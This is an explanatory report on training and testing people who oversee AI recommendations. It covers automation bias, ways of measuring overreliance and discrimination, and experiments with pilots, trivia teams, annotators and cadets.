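# Training human overseers to evaluate AI recommendations in unfamiliar situations

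## What an overseer does, and what makes a case unfamiliar

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for consequential decisions have an overseer, a person who must accept, change or reject the AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. For example, a doctor confirms or overrules a proposed diagnosis, an insurance claims handler signs off a refusal, and a military officer approves a target. Overseers are there mainly to catch wrong recommendations, which is hardest in unfamiliar cases. A case is unfamiliar if it fits no pattern the overseer has learned, if it differs from the cases developers used to build and test the system, or both.

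AI systems can fail on tasks that look easy, which makes an overseer's job harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". A system may answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. Some of those examples may no longer hold for the newest models, but an overseer still cannot assume that what is easy for a person is easy for the system.

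The evidence on training people for this work comes from three kinds of research. Psychologists have studied experts, such as fire commanders, who judge without a machine adviser. Other researchers have studied pilots and plant operators who use older automation, such as autopilots and alarms. The third and most recent kind is experiments with current AI. Findings about fire commanders or pilots may not hold for someone reading a language model's advice.

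### One recommendation, step by step

A driver with a navigation app is an overseer on a small scale. The app announces a turn at the next junction, but the car doesn't turn until the driver moves the wheel.

A driver using a navigation app first has to notice its recommendation. This is easy when a voice reads it out, but much harder when the app fails to give an important warning. She then has to decide whether to check the recommendation, though people rarely experience this as a decision. Checking every turn would make the app pointless, so a sensible driver checks when an instruction seems odd or a mistake would have serious consequences. Convenience interferes with this choice. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when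 doing so took extra effort.

A driver who does check gathers evidence from road signs, the brake lights ahead, or a passenger who knows the area. Haste interferes with this step. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports a study of pilots using older cockpit automation. When their indicators conflicted, the pilots generally took longer and looked at more information. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed the problem less accurately.

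Then the driver judges the suggested turn by weighing the app's record against what she can see on the road. Finally, she accepts the turn, changes it by taking the same detour one junction later, or rejects it and drives on.

Before an overseer can evaluate a recommendation, someone has to decide that a person should review it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) separates that decision from the later ones. The researchers watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI agents that ran on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one phase, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer for the whole team without human review, unless the team had muted it beforehand. In the other, the players gave their own answer, saw two AI answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then chose a final answer. The researchers use "delegation"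 for the choice to let an AI act unseen and "adoption" for the choice to take up an answer after seeing it, which is the only one of the two that involves an overseer.

People may reasonably make the two choices differently for the same system. One team demanded that its AI teammate be muted after the AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ. A muted AI still offered suggestions in the phase with human review, so a team could distrust the answers it gave alone and still want its suggestions.

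### Names for the ways it goes wrong

The same driver can illustrate the terms that researchers use for good and bad reliance on a system.

| Term | Meaning | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Giving an automated output too much weight and contrary information too little | Believes the app over a "road closed" sign |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong recommendation | Turns into the closed road |
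| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | Drives up to a flooded underpass because the app showed no warning |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant | Stops reading road signs |
| Overreliance | Accepting recommendations that are wrong | Takes the app's bad detours along with its good ones |
| Underreliance | Rejecting recommendations that are right | Ignores a good detour and sits in the jam |
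| Appropriate reliance | Following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when the AI is wrong | Takes the good detours and passes up the bad ones |
| Discrimination | The ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject | Can tell which detours are good |

Overseers are complacent when they check too little for the risk involved, even if the outcome is good. A driver who has stopped reading signs on a dangerous mountain road is complacent even if every instruction from the navigation app is right that day, but a driver who seldom checks an excellent app on a trivial errand is not. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automated and decision-support systems and found complacency where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the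 automated task for their attention, as it does in many real jobs.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Studies differ in what they count as overreliance. Gor and colleagues count only cases where players gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. They leave out players who had no idea and accepted the AI's wrong answer.

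Discrimination is the most important measure of whether training works. A driver who loses trust in the app and ignores it will stop making commission errors, but she will be no better at telling a good turn from a bad one.

### How experts judge, and what they cannot feel

Experienced people judge largely by recognising patterns. The fullest short account of this is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. They expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes. The paper deals mainly with people judging alone.

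In his early research, Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews and guessed that they would compare two options. They usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. If they found a flaw, they adjusted the plan, and they turned to another only when adjustment failed. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units showed a similar skill. They could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Interviewers eventually drew out the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

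Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for intuition of this quality. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through practice and prompt, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants offer such cues. People who predict the prices of individual shares have no such cues to learn, so experience makes them more confident without making them more skilled. Even an experienced firefighter has not had the chance to learn the cues in a skyscraper fire where the structure's heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged.

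People still have intuitions outside those conditions, and they feel no different. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective sign that distinguishes a sound intuition from a faulty one. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, and weak, repetitive evidence can be very consistent.

Klein saw the ability to notice that a case is abnormal as a sign of real expertise, and physicians who sense that a patient fits no known category do seem to have it. Kahneman worried about professionals who apply their knowledge to tasks where it does not hold, as when an auditor who is good with accounts receivable has to look for fraud. They reconciled the two observations by concluding that experts can detect a broken pattern in the situation before them but are poor at inspecting the source of their own judgements. An unfamiliar case therefore has a fair chance of getting a second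 look if it seems odd, but much less of one if it resembles a familiar case.

Kahneman and Klein's argument also applies to overseers, although they did not study people reviewing AI advice. Doing a task and judging a system's recommendations about it are different skills, and each needs its own cues and feedback. Someone who never learns how accepted recommendations turned out has little chance of becoming skilled at judging them, however many years they spend in the job.

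### Three kinds of unfamiliar case

A case may be new only to the person, as when the driver is in a foreign city that the app's makers have mapped thoroughly. The system's recommendation then deserves most of the weight, provided its record covers the case. Kahneman and Klein list conditions for building a statistical algorithm that can also help check this: the right variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little likelihood that conditions will change. They also cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. These studies mostly compared people with simple formulas, with no overseer involved. In the trivia matches, which did involve current AI, players who had no answer or little confidence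 in one adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so deferring was reasonable but still carried considerable risk.

A case may instead be new only to the AI system, as when workmen have dug up the driver's own street that morning and the app's data doesn't show the closure. Her judgement then deserves more weight than the app's. Kahneman and Klein insist on human supervision of algorithms partly to watch for such changes in the surroundings, and they add that operators tend to become passive once an algorithm is in charge. With current general-purpose AI, an overseer often cannot look up whether the system's training data included anything similar because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers usually limit what they disclose about that data.

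When a flood strikes the foreign city, the situation is new to both the driver and the app. Neither her experience nor its record is much use, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because both may be extending old patterns that no longer apply. She has to reason from what she can observe, ask what each conclusion assumes, and prefer actions she can undo. This is possible but difficult. In the trivia matches, teams found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the humans nor the AI had started with it. Trivia may be a harsh test, since a player cannot collect more evidence, as a doctor can by ordering a scan.

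Knowing whose judgement to prefer is useful only to someone who knows which kind of case it is, and the overseer often does not. Gor and colleagues could sort their questions afterwards into those harder for humans, harder for AI and harder for both. The players saw no such labels. Their own first answers were right 42.8% of the time and those of a randomly chosen AI teammate 59.4%, yet someone on the team, human or AI, had the right answer 81.2% of the time. (The question writers had aimed at known weaknesses of AI, so the two sides probably complemented each other more than they would in ordinary work.)

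When humans and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's stated confidence worked about as well as chance. Agreement was generally a better guide, and teams that changed their answer because their AI teammates agreed did well. But when one AI teammate agreed with a wrong human answer, teams did not adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### Coherence and correspondence

Mosier uses the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's distinction between coherence, which is whether the indications fit together, and correspondence, which is whether the judgement matches the world. This distinction helps to explain why agreement among indications can mislead. For example, a navigation app can show a route, a distance and an arrival time that are consistent with one another even though the bridge on that route is down.

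Her subject is the automated cockpit, where she thinks coherence is the main way to achieve correspondence. Pilots flying in cloud cannot see where they are, but their instruments are so reliable that pilots can normally trust them if the modes, settings and readings are all consistent. In the 1992 Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg, the pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the flight control unit was in a different mode, in which the setting "-33" produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The mismatch went unnoticed, and the aircraft flew into mountains several miles short of the airport. The two setups looked very similar, but comparing the active mode with the intended descent would have exposed the error.

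Coherence is not enough, even in a cockpit. In Mosier's example, every system is in order for landing, but a truck is stalled in the middle of the runway. People also imagine coherence that is not there. In simulator experiments, pilots justified shutting down an engine by recalling several indications of fire, none of which had been present. Mosier attributes this to experience, which can lead pilots to see what they expect.

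Her advice to look first for coherence needs some care when the adviser is a current AI system. Pilots trust cockpit instruments because they are highly reliable, and a language model's recommendation is much less reliable than an altimeter reading. The same model also produces the explanation, so an explanation that fits the recommendation shows the overseer that the output is coherent but little about whether it is true. To judge whether it is true, the overseer needs evidence from another source, such as the patient, the original document or a second instrument.

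### What training might change

Training might change how people reason once they have decided to look closely at a recommendation. It could teach them to state what the recommendation assumes and to look for ways it could be wrong. Kahneman and Klein both favour a group exercise of this sort, the premortem, in which members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why.

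It might also change what people know about the system. The trivia players began with no information about their AI teammates and learned by watching them. When two AI teammates disagreed, the players' success at picking the right AI answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. The study had no comparison group and the question themes varied, so learning may not explain the whole rise, but the rise suggests that people can learn this fairly quickly when they see results.

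Last, training might change when people check. Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable for their use of automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. This correlation, found among pilots using older automation, doesn't show whether an instructor can instil the habit in someone who lacks it. The habit would also have to work in cases that don't look unusual.

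## How overreliance is measured

To find out whether training makes someone a better overseer, researchers need to know what she would have decided without the AI system. When a claims handler refuses a claim that the system recommended refusing, researchers can't tell from her decision alone whether she followed the recommendation or reached the same view herself.

To measure overreliance, researchers usually have the overseer answer a case on her own, then show her the AI's recommendation and let her keep or change her answer. Psychologists developed this procedure to study how people take advice from one another, and it is now standard in research on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design or a version with more steps.

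### Two measures from two answers

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) derives two measures from the two answers. In the experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a kind of text classifier much older than today's language models.

They left out every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's. If all the answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. If she abandons an answer that the AI had confirmed, she has relied on neither. For the remaining cases they defined:

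- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where her first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she held firm.

Both run from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance means underreliance, and low relative self-reliance means overreliance.

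This count of overreliance, like Gor and colleagues', leaves out cases where the person was wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues defend it partly on ethical grounds, arguing that it is worse for an AI to talk someone out of a right answer than to share her mistake. But the claimant loses the money either way, and an overseer should catch a wrong recommendation even if it matches her own first impression. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted every accepted wrong recommendation as overreliance and ten used the narrower count. The other two used a scheme that labels all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. It seems best to report both the broad and the narrow count.

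### A worked example

Suppose a claims handler decides whether to pay 100 familiar claims, and then 100 unfamiliar ones from a kind of flood her company has never dealt with. In this invented example, her relative AI reliance is 0.8 and her relative self-reliance is 0.4 in both sets, and she never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it.

| | Familiar claims | Unfamiliar claims |
|---|---|---|
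| Both right at first | 50 | 25 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 25 |
| Only the handler right | 10 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Handler alone | 60 right | 45 right |
| AI alone | 80 right | 50 right |
| Handler with AI | 78 right | 53 right |
| Best possible choice between the two answers | 90 right | 70 right |
| Right answers lost through overreliance | 6 | 12 |
| Right answers lost through underreliance | 6 | 5 |

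On the familiar claims, she keeps the 50 answers that she and the AI both had right. She also switches to the AI's right answer in 24 of 30 cases and keeps her own right answer in 4 of 10, so she gets 78 right. On the unfamiliar claims, the corresponding total is 25 + 20 + 8 = 53.

She behaves the same way in both sets, but the cases she loses through overreliance double from 6 to 12 because there are twice as many cases in which only she has the right answer. Readers can't see this if a study reports the two rates but not the mix of cases. In practice, the rates may also change when cases become unfamiliar, since people who feel lost may defer more.

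Comparing the handler's results with those of the AI alone gives a different impression. Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely on AI appropriately when person and AI together do better than either alone. By that test, the handler fails on familiar claims, where she gets 78 right with the AI's help and the AI alone gets 80. She passes on unfamiliar claims, with 53 right to the AI's 50, even though she is further from the best possible result, 17 cases short instead of 12. The test is easier to pass on unfamiliar claims because the AI does worse on them.

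Simpler counts can also mislead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. In the example, it falls from 90% to 87% on the unfamiliar claims, so the handler looks slightly more independent there, even though her overreliance does twice as much harm. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she moves to the AI's answer, and it falls from 75% to 71%. Accuracy in cases of initial disagreement is more informative because it drops from 70% to 62%, but it does not show whether the added errors came from following the AI too much or too little.

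Final accuracy is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why it isn't enough. They imagine people who use an AI that is correct 70% of the time, accept half its recommendations and cannot tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Their final accuracy is 50%. Two different interventions then raise accuracy to 60%. One leads people to accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct. The other leads them to accept 90% and reject only correct ones. The two interventions would look equally good if judged by accuracy alone.

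Knowing only how often people accept advice is no better. If an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven, she may make anywhere from four to ten right decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong will, on average, never do better than an AI that beats chance. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts fewer than 80% of its recommendations will do worse than the AI alone, even if she rejects every wrong one. Both results apply to decisions with two options.

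### When the advice is a number

Some recommendations are quantities, such as the cost of repairing a flooded kitchen. For these, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If the handler first estimates £4,000, the AI recommends £6,000 and she settles on £5,000, the weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved half of the way to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the AI's figure. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice. It is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice and erratic when the two are very close, so a few such close cases can distort an average.

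The weight of advice measures how far she moved towards the AI's figure, but not whether she should have. If the repair really costs £4,500, she moved too far, since a weight of 0.25 would have been right. If it costs £7,000, she didn't move far enough, and even the AI's figure was too low. Researchers studying overreliance therefore need the true values, and they should calculate the weight separately for advice that was closer to the truth than the first estimate and advice that was further from it.

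With a numerical estimate, the handler can also compromise between her answer and the AI's, which she can't do with a yes-or-no decision. If the true cost is £5,000, she and the AI were each wrong by £1,000 in opposite directions, and her compromise is exactly right. A measure that records only whose answer she chose couldn't include this compromise, even though it was her best option.

### Telling discrimination from distrust

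Suppose a trainer spends a morning telling the handler about AI mistakes. Before the course, when the handler and the AI disagreed, she rejected wrong advice 40% of the time and right advice 20% of the time, as in the worked example. Afterwards she rejects wrong advice 60% of the time, which taken alone is a large improvement, but she also rejects right advice 37% of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate the two changes. Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have already applied it to the detection of AI errors. The "signal" here is a wrong recommendation, and rejecting it counts as detecting it. The measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d prime"):

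d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares give negative ones. Before the course, d′ is −0.253 − (−0.842), or about 0.59. After it, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.332), again about 0.59. The handler has become readier to reject advice but is no better at telling good advice from bad.

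A second quantity, the criterion, measures that readiness. It is minus half the sum of the two z values, and the lower it is, the less evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects advice. Her criterion falls from 0.55 to 0.04.

The course would still look like a success to anyone who counted only overreliance. In the worked example, her losses from overreliance would fall by a third, from 6 to 4 on the familiar claims and from 12 to 8 on the unfamiliar ones. But she would also reject more right advice, so her accuracy would drop from 78% to about 75% on the familiar claims and stay at about 53% on the unfamiliar ones. If she had learned to reject 60% of wrong advice while still rejecting only 20% of right advice, d′ would have risen to about 1.1, and her accuracy would have risen to 80% on the familiar claims and 57% on the unfamiliar ones.

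The two measures from the previous design contain the same information, but only when read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of about 72%, meaning they kept their own answer against wrong advice that often. The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. However, these people switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time and to right advice only about 30% of the time. People who ignored the content of the advice and switched in 29% of disagreements would have produced nearly the same figures, so the high self-reliance probably reflects a general reluctance to switch.

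An overall score for appropriate reliance can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data. Explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Signal detection has its own limits. The usual formula assumes that people's suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong advice. If someone rejects all of the wrong advice or none of it, z is infinite and researchers have to adjust the figures, which happens often when a test contains only a few errors.

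### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

None of these measures shows how much better a person could reasonably have done. A person may follow an AI that is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of case and happen to get one of the cases where it is wrong. Scoring by outcome counts this as overreliance, though most people would call the decision sensible.

Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that scoring by outcome can also produce contradictions. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by always following it, which suggests underreliance. Yet in several such experiments, most errors came from accepting wrong advice, which researchers call overreliance.

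Their solution is to compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and then chooses between the two answers. They calculate four scores:

- The *baseline* is what the rational decision-maker would score without looking at individual cases, by always following whichever of the person and the AI is better on average.
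- The *benchmark* is what she would score by making the best use of the information in each case.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does when they disagree.
- The last is the real person's score.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the real person's score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so that 1 represents everything combining the person and the AI could add.

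On familiar claims, the claims handler follows the AI in 30 of 40 disagreements. The AI is right in 30 of the 40, so she follows it as often as she should and her reliance loss is zero. She falls 12 cases short of the best possible score, all from discrimination loss. On unfamiliar claims, she follows the AI in 32 of 45 disagreements, although it is right in only 25. Someone who followed it that often could get at most 63 cases right, even if they chose perfectly when to follow it. She falls 17 cases short of the best possible score, 7 from reliance loss and 10 from discrimination loss.

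The two losses call for different training. Someone with a high reliance loss may need to learn how often the AI is right, while someone with a high discrimination loss needs to learn in which cases it is right. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions, they found that people followed the AI too often, but that this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The AI was an earlier question-answering system, built to be about as accurate as the participants, and the balance between the two losses may differ when either the AI or the person is much more accurate.

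Scores based on payoffs can also reflect what is at stake, provided someone decides beforehand how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake. Relative self-reliance treats every lost case alike, whether the claim was for £50 or £50,000, and whether the person's answer was much more likely to be right than the AI's or only slightly more likely.

The weak point of this measure is its benchmark. In the handler's example, it assumes that someone could always tell who was right, which the evidence available to her may not allow. With real data, Guo and colleagues estimate a range. The upper limit treats each recorded outcome as if a rational person could have foreseen it. The lower limit groups similar cases and uses the best single choice for each group. Unfamiliar cases have few or no similar cases to group with, so the ideal decision-maker's performance is hardest to estimate for the cases that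 matter most here. The framework also covers only a choice between two answers, so it gives no credit for finding a better third answer or a compromise between two estimates.

### What people say about their trust

A questionnaire is much easier to run than any of these methods. Participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", and many studies report the averages. But the ratings measure participants' attitude to the AI, not how much they rely on it when they act. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it is still the best available. An overseer with too many cases and too little time may likewise follow an AI's recommendations without trusting them.

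In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI tended to follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). Self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less reliance, while those who used the AI's explanations more tended to report more.

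Even if trust ratings correlated perfectly with how often people follow advice, they would not show whether training worked, because following advice more often is good only when the advice is right. A questionnaire cannot distinguish trainees who have become better at judging advice from those who have only become more suspicious, since both may report being more critical.

### When answering first changes the answer

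The two-answer design may reduce the overreliance it is meant to measure. Asking people to answer before they see advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a possible remedy for overreliance that makes people think before accepting advice. People who have recorded an answer may also be reluctant to change it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real jobs nobody makes an independent decision first, because the recommendation is already on the screen when the overseer opens the case.

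Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, and others saw the algorithm's estimate along with the case. The results suggest that those who answered first came closer to following the algorithm the right amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A laboratory test in which everyone answers first may therefore underestimate how much the same people would overrely on AI at work.

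One alternative is to split the participants at random. Some judge the cases alone, which shows how often people get each case right without help. Others see the advice immediately, as they would at work. Comparing the groups shows how advice changes decisions on each case, but it cannot show that a particular person abandoned a right answer. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, Tejeda and colleagues instead used a statistical model to infer how people were relying on an image classifier, without asking them to answer first.

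### Missing answers, rare errors and repeated use

Nearly all of these measures require someone to know the right answer. Laboratory researchers can choose material for which the answer is known. Schemmer and colleagues knew which hotel reviews were fake because earlier researchers had paid people to write them. At work, people may not learn the right answer for years, if ever. If the handler refuses a claim and the claimant doesn't appeal, nobody may ever learn whether the refusal was right.

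An organisation can count how often overseers agree with the AI, how often they change their minds and whether they open the documents. Those figures can reveal an overseer who approves everything in four seconds, but they cannot show whether she is right to do so. A panel of experienced overseers can judge past cases, though in an unfamiliar case the panel may share her blind spots. Managers can also place test cases with known answers among the real ones.

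Rare errors make overreliance hard to measure even when the truth is known. If an AI is right 98% of the time, 500 cases will contain about 10 wrong recommendations. The handler might have had the right answer at first in only half of those, so her relative self-reliance would be calculated from five cases. Even with ten such cases, a person who kept the right answer in four might have a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

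Researchers usually add errors so that they have enough to study. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, more than three times its natural error rate. People notice how often an AI is wrong and change their behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to overrely on highly skilled AI agents and underrely on less skilled ones. Someone who is alert when half the recommendations are wrong may not be alert when only one in fifty is. It is probably better to keep errors rare for each person and recruit many more people, so that the study has enough errors in total.

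Time adds another difficulty, since people change as they use a system. They may come to accept everything, or to ignore alerts that have too often been false, or they may learn where the system is weak. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects at any given point in time:

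| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Global | People who have had advice on every decision, against people who have never had it |
| Immediate | People who get advice for the first time, against people who have never had it |
| Habituation | People who have had advice on every decision, against people who get it for the first time |
| Skilling | People who lose the advice after long use, against people who have never had it |

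The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If advice raises accuracy by five points on first use but habituation lowers it by eight, the system reduces accuracy by three points in the long run, even though a one-hour experiment would show a benefit. To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would give some people advice throughout, give others none, and have the rest start or stop receiving it at different times. They show that the common practice of giving the same person advice on some cases and not on others can bias the results, because what the person learns from the AI carries over to the cases without it.

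The carry-over also affects the two-answer design. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after advice from an AI. After registering their plan, they noticed that repeated contact with the AI could shift the answers people gave before seeing its advice. The first answer then no longer shows what the person would have thought alone. If someone has learned from the AI to overdiagnose dengue, her first answers will already match its wrong diagnoses, and the measure of relative self-reliance will leave those cases out.

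Regular tests without the AI can partly detect overreliance. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose using these "AI-off" tests to track how unaided performance changes over time. They have tried the idea only in a computer simulation.

### What a sound test of training must contain

A test of training needs a randomly assigned comparison group that spends the same amount of time on something else, because people can improve just by using a system, as Gor and colleagues' trivia players seem to have done. Both groups should then review the same recommendations, some right and some wrong, without knowing which. The researchers should report results separately for right and wrong advice, along with final accuracy, how serious the mistakes were, and a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, such as d′. They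 should report all of these separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases, and state how often only the person, only the AI, both or neither had the right answer at first.

At least some participants should see the advice immediately if that is how they will see it at work. The test should include problems that the AI fails to flag so that it can measure omission errors, and it should record what people check so that it can measure complacency. A second test after some weeks of regular use of the system would show whether the training's effect lasts.

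The participants and the AI should also resemble the people and the AI in the real job. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used simulated advice instead of a working AI. Such studies can compare measures cheaply, but a crowd worker judging hotel reviews is a poor substitute for a claims handler with ten years' experience of flood claims.

Perhaps the most important requirement for unfamiliar cases is to test trainees on kinds of error they haven't practised. Suppose they learn from claims in which the AI overlooked an exclusion in the policy. If they later catch more overlooked exclusions, they have learned to recognise that fault, which is useful but is little evidence of what they will do when the AI misreads an invoice or accepts a forged photograph. The researchers should choose faults of those other kinds in advance and keep them hidden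 from the trainers. The test should also include correct recommendations that resemble the practised fault, such as approving a claim with an exclusion that doesn't apply, because a trainee who has learned only to be suspicious of exclusions will reject those too.

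## How strongly people follow wrong recommendations

How often people follow a wrong recommendation depends heavily on the task. In one recent experiment, people with no special training missed 18% of one kind of supposed AI error and 69% of another.

Research on the problem began with older automation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a shortcut that replaces a careful search for information. The pilots mentioned earlier, who shut down an engine and afterwards recalled signs of fire that had never appeared, were taking part in cockpit simulator research. Newer experiments are probably a better guide to what overseers of AI will do, because a current AI system offers a fluent answer to almost any question, while a cockpit alarm covers one fault.

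### Aircraft, emissions and films

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which set the same task for 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice aircraft with feedback, they judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. There was no real AI, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

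The researchers counted errors only in the five easier cases, where people could see enough to check the advice. When the supposed AI was wrong, the public switched to its answer in an estimated 18.2% of cases and the cadets in 8.3%. (The paper also gives rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier cases with AI advice, right or wrong.)

Even the higher figures understate how readily people deferred to the AI, because they include cases where someone had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. During practice, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and the cadets 77%. If they did about as well in the test, the public gave up roughly a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about a ninth.

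In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the annotation experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves and modeled the errors on the kinds that language models make on this task. They scored participants' responses to the last seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

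Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The most dramatic results come from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these questions because their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Such details rarely appear in online text, so the model tended to invent an answer. The experiments therefore don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Several stronger models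 frequently answered all but the hardest question correctly.

Participants could always decline to answer. Without AI, they declined 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in a repeat. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as recommendations usually do at work. In that experiment, with no money at stake, the share declined fell from 35% to 1%.

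Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. Access to the AI therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about two thirds on average. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it also raised people's average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM's news site, IBM Think, interviewed Capraro about it.

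An overseer who says "I don't know" can then ask for more evidence or pass the case to a colleague. If a confident recommendation keeps her from admitting that she doesn't know, the cases she understands least will go through unexamined.

### Effort, time and money

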